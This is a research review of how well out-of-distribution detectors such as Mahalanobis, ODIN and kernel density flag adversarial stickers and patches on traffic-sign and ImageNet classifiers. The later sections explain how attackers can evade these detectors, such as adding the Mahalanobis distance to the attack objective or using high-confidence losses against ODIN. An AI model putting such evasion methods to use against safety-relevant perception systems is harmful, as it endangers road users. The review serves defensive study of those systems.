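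On AdvNet, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 81.2% with LISA-CNN and 79.9% with GTSRB-CNN. VG had 89.43% with LISA-CNN and 97.81% with GTSRB-CNN. ED has no AUROC because it gives only a yes or a no. Kaur and colleagues used AdvNet to choose ED's smoothing filter.

For the Mahalanobis detector (MD), they chose a threshold that flagged 50% of the stickered images and 8% of the clean ones on both networks. VG's thresholds flagged 80% of the stickered images and 19% of the clean ones on LISA-CNN, and 95% and 4% on GTSRB-CNN. They explain that MD caught so few stickered images because its threshold was set to keep false alarms low. To catch 80% of the stickered images on LISA-CNN, MD would have had to flag about 45% of the clean ones.

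### The videos

Kaur and colleagues shot the videos in daylight at 30 frames per second, starting on average 15 metres from the sign and moving closer. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and shows a single stop, yield or Speed Limit 35 sign, either clean or with stickers applied as they were for AdvNet. An object detector trained on AdvNet's clean images picked out the frames that contained a sign.

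The next table gives the detector's accuracy on single frames, averaged over the videos of each kind. Accuracy is the share of frames the detector passed for clean signs and the share it flagged for stickered signs. The last column shows how often the classifier read the sign correctly.

| Network and sign | MD | ED | VG | Classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, clean stop | 97.4% | 86.8% | 87.4% | 93.8% |
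| LISA-CNN, stickered stop | 83.7% | 92.7% | 97.3% | 1.6% |
| LISA-CNN, clean Speed Limit 35 | 72.0% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 93.8% |
| LISA-CNN, stickered Speed Limit 35 | 82.2% | 34.0% | 95.8% | 0.5% |
| LISA-CNN, clean yield | 61.8% | 95.8% | 92.6% | 99.2% |
| LISA-CNN, stickered yield | 34.0% | 68.5% | 86.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB-CNN, clean stop | 73.8% | 91.2% | 85.8% | 82.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN, stickered stop | 48.5% | 86.0% | 77.2% | 13.9% |

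The stickers fooled the classifiers much more often here than in AdvNet. LISA-CNN correctly classified 36% of AdvNet's stickered stop signs but less than 2% of the filmed ones. Kaur and colleagues do not discuss the difference, which may come from sticker placement or the more uniform conditions.

The Mahalanobis detector did well on LISA-CNN's stop signs, flagging 83.7% of the stickered frames and only 2.6% of the clean ones. It caught most of the stickered speed limit signs, but it also falsely flagged 28% of the clean ones. On yield signs, it flagged slightly more of the clean frames (38.2%) than the stickered ones (34%).

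ED had the same kind of trouble with a different sign, flagging 34% of the stickered speed limit frames and 51.8% of the clean ones. ED flags a frame when its filtering changes LISA-CNN's prediction, so this happened on more than half of the clean frames. The filter may blur the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another, since they are tiny in an image 32 pixels wide, but the experiment did not test this.

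### Does the Mahalanobis detector fail?

Kaur and colleagues write that MD works quite well on stop and speed limit signs with LISA-CNN but poorly on yield signs. Their broader complaint is that MD and ED perform very differently from one sign or network to another. MD's lowest figures, 34% and 48.5% of stickered frames caught, are therefore not enough to conclude that it fails on physical attacks in general.

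MD detected stickered stop signs on GTSRB-CNN at a rate of 48.5% in new video footage. The researchers had chosen a threshold that catches 50% of the stickered images in AdvNet, so this result is close to their target and is not evidence that MD failed when applied to video instead of photographs. A lower threshold would have raised both the detection rate and the number of false alarms.

VG's thresholds aimed for 80% and 95%, so comparing the detectors on stickered frames alone favours VG from the start. Balanced accuracy is fairer because it charges each detector for its false alarms too. Averaging the three LISA-CNN signs equally gives:

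| Network and sign | MD | ED | VG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, stop | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| LISA-CNN, Speed Limit 35 | 77% | 41% | 91% |
| LISA-CNN, yield | 48% | 82% | 89% |
| LISA-CNN, mean of the three signs | 72% | 71% | 91% |
| GTSRB-CNN, stop | 61% | 89% | 82% |

VG clearly does best on LISA-CNN, where MD and ED are level. On GTSRB-CNN, the best detector is ED, which was built to remove digital noise. This counts against the idea that detectors designed for digital attacks can't detect stickers. But the result is weaker evidence for ED than it seems, because GTSRB-CNN was tested only on stop signs, and ED had already done well on stop signs with LISA-CNN.

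The stop sign is also the only sign on which the two networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, can be compared. From LISA-CNN to GTSRB-CNN, ED's balanced accuracy hardly changed, VG's fell by about 11 points and MD's fell by about 29. Each network had its own stickers, but a large part of MD's drop came from clean signs. MD passed 97.4% of the clean stop-sign frames with LISA-CNN and 73.8% with GTSRB-CNN.

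False alarms are also the main surprise when the videos are compared with AdvNet. The next table shows the thresholds' results on the photographs and on the videos, again averaged over LISA-CNN's three signs.

| Detector and network | Stickered flagged, AdvNet | Stickered flagged, videos | Clean flagged, AdvNet | Clean flagged, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD, LISA-CNN | 50% | 66.6% | 8% | 22.9% |
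| MD, GTSRB-CNN | 50% | 48.5% | 8% | 26.2% |
| VG, LISA-CNN | 80% | 93.1% | 19% | 11.5% |
| VG, GTSRB-CNN | 95% | 77.2% | 4% | 14.2% |

On LISA-CNN, MD flagged a larger share of both adversarial and clean inputs in the videos than in AdvNet, and its balanced accuracy barely changed, going from 71% to 72%. On GTSRB-CNN, it caught about the same share of attacks in the videos, but its false alarms more than tripled and its balanced accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. VG's balanced accuracy fell further on that network, from 95.5% to 81.5%, although it started from a much higher level.

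A different threshold would probably not have helped MD. The alternative setting on LISA-CNN flagged 80% of stickered images and about 45% of clean ones. Its balanced accuracy on AdvNet would have been about 67.5%, slightly worse than at the setting the researchers chose. They also report that MD had more false alarms than VG at any given catch rate on AdvNet, so its lower ranking there comes from its scores rather than the choice of threshold. Kaur and colleagues give no AUROC for the videos, so we don't know how MD would rank on them at other thresholds.

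The yield sign is the strongest remaining evidence that MD fails. MD flagged more clean frames than stickered ones, which the choice of threshold does not explain. Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but MD would also have missed some of the 34% it caught.

Unsuccessful stickers can't account for MD's low detection rate. LISA-CNN read 22.3% of the stickered yield frames correctly and misread the other 77.7%, but MD flagged only 34% of all the stickered frames. Even if LISA-CNN misread every frame that MD flagged, at least 43.7% of the stickered frames fooled the classifier and got past MD as well. MD's false alarms on clean yield signs were not useful warnings of classifier errors either, because LISA-CNN read 99.2% of those frames correctly.

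Kaur and colleagues suspect MD's Gaussian assumption, but they did not test this explanation.

### How far the results can be trusted

The test used few videos. A 12-second video at 30 frames per second has about 360 frames, but Kaur and colleagues caution that their yield-sign figures may be inaccurate because they come from only a few tens of frames. Neighbouring frames are also far from independent, since they show the same sign in the same light.

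The results for whole videos suggest that the real sample is smaller still. When each detector took a majority vote over all the frames up to the current one, MD was right on 33.3% of the stickered yield frames, 60% of the clean yield frames and 50% of GTSRB-CNN's stickered stop frames. One would expect such fractions if MD got some videos entirely right and the others entirely wrong. Kaur and colleagues mention five videos, which fits the 60% but not the 33.3%. Six videos would fit the 33.3%, as two out of six, and also VG's 83.3% on the same stickered yield signs, as five out of six.

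If MD did catch two of the six videos, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate on such videos is about 4% to 78%. The yield-sign result is good evidence that MD can miss a stickered sign throughout an approach, but poor evidence of how often that happens or whether stickered yield signs are harder to detect than other stickered signs.

All the stickers came from one attack, RP2, which produces black and white rectangles, and the experiment put them on flat signs, so the results are weak evidence about colourful patches or printed textures. Kaur and colleagues also tested patches in the same paper, but they pasted them into image files and used no camera. The RP2 stickers were designed only to fool the classifier, without keeping MD's score low, so the catch rates are an optimistic guide to how MD would perform against a determined attacker. When Lee and colleagues introduced the detector,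 they generated images that minimise the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class and concluded that their method was robust to them. However, those images looked like random noise and were digital files that didn't have to work as stickers on a physical sign.

The networks are small and old, so this experiment can't show whether MD would do better on the features of a modern network. RP2 still works on newer designs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) put two printed bars, covering about 19% of the surface, on a real Speed Limit 35 sign and photographed it from four distances. Without the paper's proposed defence, four networks, including two transformers, read the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. The test included no detector, and 16 cases is a small sample, so recent physical experiments can be small too.

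Every detector was set up using AdvNet, which contains the same kind of attack that the detector later had to catch. Someone who installs a detector in a car will usually not have photographs of the attacker's stickers. The results are therefore more likely to overstate the detectors' performance than to understate it, and a balanced accuracy of 72% for MD is not impressive given this advantage. But the advantage did not always carry over to the videos. A threshold chosen to pass a fixed share of clean frames from the camera in use, as Lee and colleagues did with clean test images, would need no stickered signs and might have kept MD's false alarms closer to the intended 8%.

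VG's developers ran all the comparisons, and three people who worked on the video study had also worked on the original VG paper. Developers tend to know their own detector best and spend the most time on it, which may have favored VG. There is no sign that they hid unwelcome results, since they report that ED beat VG on GTSRB-CNN. Kantaros and colleagues had tried VG with 14 different image changes on AdvNet and found that strong brightening worked best on both networks. The 89.43% for LISA-CNN is the best of those 14 results and was measured on the same images used to choose brightening, so it may overstate VG's performance. MD's 81.2% on LISA-CNN is higher than ten of the 14 VG results, but its 79.9% on GTSRB-CNN is higher than only four. The videos were new footage, so this problem does not affect VG's lead there.

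It is harder to tell how much effort Kaur and colleagues put into configuring MD. They say they used AdvNet to configure all the detectors, but they report neither MD's layer weights nor the size of its input step. They also don't make clear whether the class means came from the networks' original training images or from AdvNet's clean photographs. Their formula for the input step lacks the sign function in the original formula, which could be an error in the text or a real difference in the code.

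Such details can matter a lot. The input step and the sum over layers both made a large difference in Lee and colleagues' own tests on unfamiliar images. If the sign experiment used a weak version of MD, its figures understate what the method can do, and the gap between MD and VG is the first result to doubt.

### The missing digital attack

Testing the larger claim, that a detector which copes with digital attacks loses accuracy on physical ones, requires measuring its accuracy on both kinds of attack against the same network. Kaur and colleagues measured it only on physical attacks. They did not run FGSM, PGD or any other digital attack against LISA-CNN or GTSRB-CNN, so their results cannot show whether MD is less accurate on physical attacks than on digital ones.

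Lee and colleagues, and more recently Kaul and colleagues, tested MD on digital attacks, but they used different networks and pictures from the sign test. Kaul and colleagues' pictures showed things such as dolphins and trilobites. Comparing the sign results with theirs therefore mixes the effect of the stickers with the effects of the network, the image size and the subject.

Even taken at face value, the comparison doesn't show a clear drop. MD's AUROC was about 80% on AdvNet, but in the original digital tests it was as low as 77.57% against DeepFool, even with weights fitted on that attack. The AdvNet figures could therefore occur even if stickers were no harder for MD to detect than a difficult digital attack.

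Results for a related detector show how misleading a comparison across networks can be. Kantaros and colleagues tested a method based on kernel density estimation (KDE), which, like MD, compares an image's inner features with those of the training images. Against PGD, a digital attack, its AUROC was between 95.9% and 96.9% on a network trained on CIFAR-10 but between 43.2% and 47.6% on one trained on ImageNet. Only the network and the images had changed. On AdvNet's stickered signs, KDE reached 81.56%, so stickers seem harder to detect than PGD when compared with the CIFAR-10 result but much easier when compared with the ImageNet result.

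The sign experiment has no control to show whether MD reacts to the attack or merely to black and white rectangles on a sign. One control would be to alter the existing clean photographs digitally with PGD or Carlini-Wagner and score them with the same fitted MD, which would take little work. Another would use harmless stickers of the same size and colour, placed where they do not fool the classifier. Kantaros and colleagues ran a loosely similar check on VG by adding random noise to clean image files, and found that VG barely distinguished the noisy images from the originals.

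The digital control would be most informative for the yield sign. If MD did well on digitally attacked yield signs and badly on stickered ones, the stickers would be the likely cause. If it did badly on both, the problem would be LISA-CNN's features for that class or how the researchers fitted MD. MD raised false alarms on 38.2% of yield-sign frames without stickers, which gives some reason to suspect the features or the fitting.

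## What do tests on patches and other physical changes show?

The sign videos of Kaur and colleagues cover one kind of sticker and two small networks. Researchers have also tested detectors on colourful patches, on larger networks and on photographs from public places, though several of these tests used no printer or camera. Physical tests are rare in this field, partly because of their cost. *REAP* explains that large physical experiments are not practical at present, so researchers either attach patches to a few real objects or simulate them in image files. Karunanayake and colleagues list 16 methods for handling both unfamiliar and attacked images, and every attack or corruption they list for these methods is a change to an image file.

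### A patch pasted into ImageNet photographs

In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues tested the same three detectors, MD, ED and VG, on the kind of adversarial patch that Brown and colleagues invented. They trained a patch to make ResNet-50 classify images as "toaster", then pasted it at random positions in ImageNet images. ResNet-50 has 50 layers and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. It is much larger than the sign networks and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels instead of 32 by 32.

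The table gives the results, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two rates.

| Detector | AUROC | Patched images flagged | Clean images flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 84.5% | 80% | 24.9% | 78% |
| VG | 90.2–93.5% | 90% | 14.8% | 88% |
| ED | none (yes or no only) | 97% | 32.5% | 82% |

VG's two AUROC values come from a weak and a strong brightness change, and its other figures come from a setting in between. ED caught almost every patch but also flagged a third of the clean photographs. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, such as similar breeds of dog, so ED's smoothing may be enough to change the predicted class when two classes score closely.

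The researchers tried several filters for ED and reported the best one, which they apparently chose using the same patched images that produced the final figures. So ED would probably do slightly worse on new images.

Kaur and colleagues say these results further support the claim that detectors designed for digital attacks or unfamiliar data may perform poorly on physical attacks. MD's results support this only weakly, because its AUROC of 84.5% is higher than the 81.2% and 79.9% it reached on AdvNet's photographed stickers and than some of its original results on digital attacks. The difference from AdvNet is clearer in the false alarms. To catch 80% of the attacked images, MD had to flag 24.9% of the clean images in this test, compared with about 45% on AdvNet with LISA-CNN.

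The network, the image size, the subject and the attack itself all changed between the two tests. Any of these, or the printing and photographing, could explain why MD did worse on the physical attack. The choice of network alone made a considerable difference for VG, whose AUROC on this type of patch was 84.92% with Inception v3, 93.5% with ResNet-50, 95.93% with VGG19 and 96.35% with VGG16. MD has a figure only for ResNet-50, so this test doesn't show how much its AUROC depends on the network.

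The appendix also omits the size of the patch and how often it made ResNet-50 classify the image as a toaster. Both affect how hard the detection task was. A larger patch fools the network more often, but it also covers more of the picture and probably shifts the features further from those of a normal photograph. As with the stickers, there was no harmless control, so the AUROC of 84.5% may only show that MD detects foreign objects. That is useful, but a system that flags every unusual object in a street would raise many false alarms.

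### Kernel density estimation on digital and photographed attacks

Kantaros and colleagues are unusual in having tested one feature-based detector, kernel density estimation (KDE), on both digital attacks and photographed signs. In its usual form, KDE takes the features f(x) at the last hidden layer and computes a density:

density(x) = (1/N) Σ exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summing over N training images

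A training image whose features are close to those of x adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The width σ determines what counts as close. A low density means few training images resemble x, so the detector raises an alarm.

KDE and MD can disagree, for example when the training images of a class form two separate clusters. The class mean then lies in the empty gap between them. MD gives a new image in the gap a low warning score because it is near the mean, while KDE gives it a high score because no training images are nearby. However, KDE has to store the features of every training image, which took about 4.8 gigabytes for ImageNet.

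The researchers digitally attacked three standard datasets, including MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. They used FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack at several strengths each. On the two smaller datasets, they also used a saliency-map attack, which picks out the pixels that most affect the chosen class.

| Images | Attack | KDE's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digital, 13 settings | 56.2–92.0% |
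| CIFAR-10 | digital, 13 settings | 80.8–96.9% |
| ImageNet | digital, 10 settings | 43.2–54.9% |
| AdvNet, LISA-CNN | photographed stickers | 81.56% |
| Drive-by frames, LISA-CNN | photographed stickers and posters | 99.63% |

The last two rows show that physical attacks are not always harder than digital ones for detectors of this kind. KDE's AUROC on AdvNet is more than 26 points above its best result on ImageNet, and its AUROC on the drive-by frames is higher than on any digital attack.

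The inventors of the RP2 sticker attack recorded the drive-by frames with a phone mounted in a car, which they drove straight towards a stop sign at up to 20 miles per hour, starting about 250 feet away. Kantaros and colleagues used 33 frames of the clean sign and 42 frames of attacked signs, some with stickers and some covered by a printed poster. LISA-CNN classified every clean frame correctly and misclassified 40 of the 42 attacked frames.

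The drive-by frames are an easy set. VG separated the clean and attacked frames perfectly at six brightness settings. The frames also come from very few drives, so any difference in light or background between the clean and attacked drives would have helped a detector. AdvNet and the drive-by set both contain photographed RP2 attacks on the same network, yet their results differ by 18 points, so physical attacks evidently vary widely in how hard they are to detect.

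These results don't support a rule that physical attacks are easier to detect, either. KDE was close to chance on ImageNet for every attack at every strength, which suggests that it doesn't work on that dataset. CIFAR-10 is a fairer comparison in one respect, since its images are the same size as AdvNet's. KDE did better on 12 of the 13 digital settings for CIFAR-10 than on the stickers.

KDE's set-up for AdvNet may also have given it an advantage. Kantaros and colleagues trained the classifier that KDE needs on 80% of the AdvNet images and measured KDE's AUROC on the rest. Many images in the two sets are probably nearly identical, because they show the same signs photographed with the same phone. A detector in a car would have to work on signs that were not in its training data.

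The digital tests also count a clean image as an attack if the network misclassifies it, and ResNet-50 misclassifies more than a quarter of the clean ImageNet images. But this can't explain KDE's failure on ImageNet, where its overall AUROC is typically about 47%. Even if KDE had wrongly ranked every misclassified clean image as more normal than all the correctly classified ones, its AUROC on the attacked images alone would still have been only about 60%, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

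Even the digital results may depend on details of the set-up. Kantaros and colleagues note that their results for KDE on CIFAR-10 contradict an earlier study by Carlini and Wagner, which found that KDE performed poorly.

On AdvNet with LISA-CNN, KDE reaches 81.56% and MD 81.2%. Unlike MD, KDE does not assume that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. The small gap is at most a hint that this assumption is not MD's main weakness on stickers, because the two detectors were set up differently and KDE's figure comes from only a fifth of the images.

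### Classifiers trained to recognise patches

A larger set of patched images comes from Ojaswee, Agarwal and Ratha (2023), in *Benchmarking Image Classifiers for Physical Out-of-Distribution Examples Detection*. In the title, "out-of-distribution" refers to the patched images, and the detectors are image classifiers trained on labelled examples of such images. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, also describe the 2023 detectors as fine-tuned networks. The 2023 accuracies therefore don't directly measure how well an OOD score such as MD or ODIN detects patches.

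The images aren't strictly physical either. In a short version of their study, *Robustness Benchmarking of Image Classifiers for Physical Adversarial Attack Detection*, Ojaswee and Agarwal describe pasting ten patches onto each of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, which gave 20,000 patched images. They did the same with 2,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, which they used only for testing. The patches came from *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a public dataset, and each targets a different class, such as "banana", "typewriter" or "sock". The dataset's creators had also printed their patches, applied them to three objects and taken 90 photographs to test how well the attack worked in the real world.

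Ojaswee and Agarwal fine-tuned four networks to tell clean images from images with one particular patch, then tested them on all ten patches. The table shows results averaged over the ten choices of training patch. If clean and patched images are equally common, guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Network | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 78.2% | 71.6% |
| VGG16 | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.8% | 70.2% |
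| NASMobileNet | 70.6% | not reported |

These averages include the patch the network had trained on, so accuracy on the other nine must be lower. Accuracy also varied widely between patches. When VGG16 trained on one of the patches, its accuracy had a mean of 80.57% and a standard deviation of 20.28 points across the tests, so it must have recognised some patches almost perfectly and others poorly. NASMobileNet's accuracy fell by only about 3 points on new patches, but its accuracy on the patch it had trained on was already at least 17.4 points below that of the other networks.

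Kumar and Agarwal repeated the experiment with the same ten patches and a different kind of detector. They trained simple classifiers on features from VGG16 or from a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. For a patch seen in training, AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules, reached about 99% accuracy with VGG16 features. For new patches, the best combination was ViT features with a linear classifier, which reached 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Adding random noise to the test images lowered its accuracy by another 5 to 6 points. The researchers warn that the near-perfect figure for known patches "can provide a false sense of security".

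A linear rule learned from one patch finds many of the others, so the features do contain some information common to different patches. MD uses features too, but it measures their distance from clean images instead of learning what a patch looks like, so it should depend less on which patch it was fitted on. It still depends on this somewhat, because Lee and colleagues fit the weights of its layers on examples of abnormal images. But MD has only one weight per layer to fit, whereas a linear classifier on ViT features has hundreds, so MD's performance should drop less on a new patch. Fitting MD on one of these ten patches and testing it on the other nine would show whether it does.

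A high accuracy in these tests also doesn't mean that a detector catches successful attacks. The creators of ImageNet-Patch optimised the patches against three older networks, and Kumar and Agarwal measured how well they work on others:

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on patched images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (one of the three older networks) | 76.08% | 29.78% |
| VGG16 | 78.30% | 46.45% |
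| ResNet-50 | 82.70% | 60.85% |
| ViT | 85.10% | 82.68% |

The patches hardly affect the transformer, so even a perfect patch detector would raise most of its alarms on images that the transformer gets right. An operator might still want to know that somebody is putting up adversarial patches, but MD and ODIN were designed to judge whether an input is unusual for a particular network, and a patch that doesn't change the network's output may well not make the input unusual.

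### Photographs of printed patches

*APRICOT* is a dataset of over 1,000 annotated photographs of printed patches in public places. The patches' position, distance, lighting and viewing angle vary naturally, in ways that digitally pasted patches can't fully imitate. The patches target three object detectors trained on COCO images and are meant to make them report an object that isn't there.

*APRICOT* also tested ways to flag the patches. One was a supervised detector trained on synthetic examples. Others, including kernel density estimation, were unsupervised methods, which learn what normal images look like and need no labelled patches. It concluded that both approaches can flag printed patches effectively. This is encouraging for detectors that work from features, because the tests used real patches and real cameras.

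Results on APRICOT patches are only indirect evidence about MD. An APRICOT patch is a separate, brightly patterned object in a natural scene, so it may stand out far more than stickers on a stop sign, which slightly change the appearance of a known object. The networks also differ, since an object detector examines many regions of a scene, while a classifier gives the whole picture one label. With an object detector, MD or ODIN would have to score each region separately, and the result would depend on how tightly the region fits around the patch.

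*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) argues that the APRICOT dataset is too limited for judging defences because it covers too few attacks and doesn't sort its patches by the type of network they attack. The paper's own dataset has 94 types of patch and 94,000 images, and its tests assume that the attacker knows the network under attack. A defence that flags the APRICOT patches could still fail against a newer or better-informed attack.

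### Painted roads and changes in light

In their review of earlier work, Kaur and colleagues mention two OOD detectors that were tested on a physical type of attack before the sign videos. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) trained a network to compress and rebuild normal images, and they treat an image as unfamiliar if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. Yang and colleagues (2022) compute prototypes from the training data and measure an image's distance from them, which makes their detector similar to MD.

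Both tests used an attack from Boloor and colleagues, who painted black lines on a road to mislead a network that steers a car. They developed the attack in a driving simulator, so the two detectors were probably tested on rendered images, which involve no real paint, lens or sensor. The network also had to choose a steering command rather than identify signs, so these tests are weak evidence about stickers on signs, even for a detector that resembles MD.

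OOD detectors can fail on ordinary photographs without any attack. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) photographed familiar pictures 202,000 times while varying the light and camera settings. Existing OOD detectors did not cope with these changes. Most earlier benchmarks had imitated such changes by altering image files.

This matters for stickers because a detector has to tell an attacked sign from a clean one under whatever light and camera settings the car has. If a change in exposure moves a clean sign's score as much as a sticker does, no threshold will separate the two. Such shifts may explain why MD flagged 8% of AdvNet's clean photographs but 23% to 26% of the clean video frames, since the types of sign were the same and only the recording conditions had changed. Neither study tested this explanation. Researchers could test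 it by filming one clean sign at several exposures and comparing the spread of its scores with the shift that a sticker causes.

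## Has ODIN been tested on physical attacks?

There seems to be no published test of ODIN on photographs of physical attacks such as printed stickers or patches, although there could be one in an appendix that has gone unnoticed. Kaur and colleagues tested MD, ED and VG, but their results don't show how ODIN would perform, because ODIN ranks images by how far the top logit lies above the average logit, and none of those detectors does.

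Several studies have tested ODIN or similar confidence scores on altered image files, and a few have recorded how confident networks are about photographed attacks.

### ODIN on altered files

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) came closest to a physical test in *Better the Devil you Know*, which used both ODIN and printed attacks. To test ODIN, they used PGD to alter images from outside the network's classes until the network assigned them a randomly chosen class. The network was a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, and ODIN's threshold passed 95% of familiar images.

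ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered images from every unfamiliar set. When PGD could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, ODIN missed 69% to 82% of the altered photographs and handwritten digits. With changes of up to 16, it missed 97.4% to 99.8%. ODIN missed only 4.2% of the altered images that started as random noise, but with a Wide ResNet it missed nearly all of these too.

ODIN failed because it relies on networks being less confident on unfamiliar images. In an example with CIFAR-10 networks, average confidence was 0.53 on unaltered unfamiliar images and 1.00 on altered ones, about the same as on familiar images (0.99). Sehwag and colleagues point out that evading such a detector and producing a confident wrong answer are the same goal for an attacker.

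They also printed altered logos and invented signs. A traffic-sign network with 98.5% test accuracy classified the invented signs as the attacker's chosen class in 95.2% of cases. The section on printed signs reports that the network's confidence was high but gives no ODIN score. *DARTS* also reports high confidence for its printed signs under varied physical conditions. Scoring these prints with ODIN would have tested it physically on the task it was designed for, which is detecting unfamiliar inputs such as logos. A stop sign with stickers is a different problem because the sign is familiar and probably starts with a high score. The attacker only has to keep the score high while changing the class.

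ODIN has also been tested on a traffic-sign classifier. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors, including ODIN, on 79 datasets and concluded that they were no more accurate than a random monitor. That conclusion covers new classes, noise, badly corrupted images and changes such as altered brightness as well as attacks, so it doesn't show how well ODIN detects attacked signs. They also define adversarial inputs as small modifications, which excludes conspicuous stickers.

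Their method scores each alarm in two ways, by whether the image was unfamiliar and by whether the classifier was wrong. An alarm on a familiar image is a mistake by the first measure, but a success by the second if it rejects a wrong prediction. With stickered signs, the same method would separate alarms that prevent a misreading from alarms that reject a sign the classifier had read correctly.

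### An attack confined to a small square

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tests 16 detectors, including ODIN and MD, on four attacks. Three of the attacks, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, can change the whole image. The fourth, masked PGD, is the best available stand-in for a sticker. It changes only a square at a random position, with no limit on how much each pixel may change. The square is 8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR images (about 6% of the image) and 60 by 60 on ImageNet (about 7% of a standard 224 by 224 input).

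Masked PGD makes a conspicuous change to a small region, as a sticker does. But it edits the image file directly and computes a new pattern for each image, so it can succeed much more easily than a real sticker.

The table gives AUROC in percent, with ODIN first and MD second.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.16 / 79.22 | 90.19 / 51.31 | 72.56 / 52.93 |
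| DeepFool | 83.99 / 79.60 | 68.00 / 52.53 | 65.46 / 49.18 |
| PGD | 33.25 / 84.48 | 17.58 / 84.18 | 0.91 / 99.95 |
| Masked PGD | 74.11 / 69.86 | 62.09 / 50.63 | 15.89 / 89.98 |

On ImageNet, an AUROC of 15.89% means that ODIN scored the image with the altered square as more familiar than a clean image in about 84% of pairs. Raising the threshold to flag more images can't fix this, because ODIN would flag most clean images before it flagged most attacked ones. Flagging unusually high scores instead would raise the AUROC to 84.11%, but it would miss the low-scoring, unfamiliar objects that ODIN was built to catch.

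The result is less clear on the CIFAR networks, where ODIN did better than MD on the altered squares, possibly because the attack was weaker there. Masked PGD fooled the network on 68% of CIFAR-10 images, 88% of CIFAR-100 images and 98% of ImageNet images, and ODIN's AUROC fell as that rate rose. With only three networks, this is weak evidence at most for that explanation.

Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate. They credit only two Mahalanobis-based detectors with partial success, on ImageNet with ResNet-50 against FGSM, PGD and masked PGD. Their figures only partly support this, since the standard MD was close to chance on FGSM (52.93%) and the other Mahalanobis variant was close to chance on masked PGD (50.99%). ODIN beat the standard MD in eight of the twelve comparisons in the table above. It is weak only on the PGD attacks, where it often ranks attacked images as more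 familiar than clean ones.

The difference between DeepFool and PGD suggests why. DeepFool tends to stop just past the point where the prediction changes, when two classes are almost tied. PGD keeps increasing the network's error for a set number of steps, which can take the image far past that point and make the network very confident in the wrong class. For all three networks, ODIN's AUROC was well above chance on DeepFool and well below chance on PGD.

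### Heavily altered images that keep their label

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) compared confidence scores with MD on images altered far more than a stickered sign. An optimiser changes each image heavily while preserving the network's original, correct answer. The most heavily altered images look like coloured noise. In a pilot, five people recognised only about 8% of them, while a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 labelled them all correctly with a confidence of about 1. The network's accuracy was perfect partly because Borji kept only images that retained their label.

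Borji set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of clean images. The detector based on the largest softmax value flagged none of the altered images, and MD flagged all of them. For ordinary PGD attacks, which do cause a wrong answer, the softmax detector flagged 0% and MD flagged 98%.

The energy score also flagged none of the heavily altered images. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) defines it, at a temperature of 1, as

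E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

and treats high values as suspicious. When one logit is much larger than the rest, −E is close to that logit. The logarithm of the softmax confidence is the same formula with the largest logit subtracted from every logit first, so it discards their overall level. In one example, softmax confidence was 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, while −E was 11.19 and 7.11.

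Borji recommends feature distances over "softmax/energy/temperature methods", a group that includes ODIN, but did not test ODIN. Given the energy result, ODIN would probably have missed these images too. If energy flags none of them, their top logits are probably not unusually low. ODIN flags an image when the gap between its top logit and the others is small, which would happen here only if the other logits had risen.

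MD achieved its perfect result against an attacker who ignored the detector. When Borji added the Mahalanobis distance to the optimiser's objective with a weight of 0.001, MD's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The images were as heavily altered as before, and the network still labelled them all correctly. An MD fitted on different data also caught none of them, so the attacker doesn't need access to the exact detector. Even against an attacker unaware of the detector, MD caught only 43% to 50% of the images on a small vision transformer. A detector that compares an image's features with those of its nearest neighbours flagged none of the standard versions, so using features doesn't guarantee detection.

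### When would ODIN flag a sticker?

At a high temperature, ODIN's ranking depends on the gap between an image's top logit and its mean logit, apart from the effect of the input preprocessing step. If a sticker raises the logit for "Speed Limit 45" above the clean sign's logit for "stop" and leaves the mean unchanged, the gap grows and ODIN gives the stickered sign a more in-distribution score than the clean one. But if the sticker only lowers the logit for "stop" until another class is slightly ahead, the gap shrinks and ODIN may flag the sign.

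The attacker's choice of objective influences which of these happens. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling as the target's logit rises, so the optimiser always has a reason to push further. Sehwag and colleagues also use a loss from Carlini and Wagner, which for target class t is

max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t, −κ )

This loss stops improving once the target leads every other class by κ. With κ = 0, optimisation can stop as soon as the target ties with the top competing class, leaving the network with low confidence in the target. An attacker who expects ODIN would choose a large κ, which requires the network to misclassify with high confidence.

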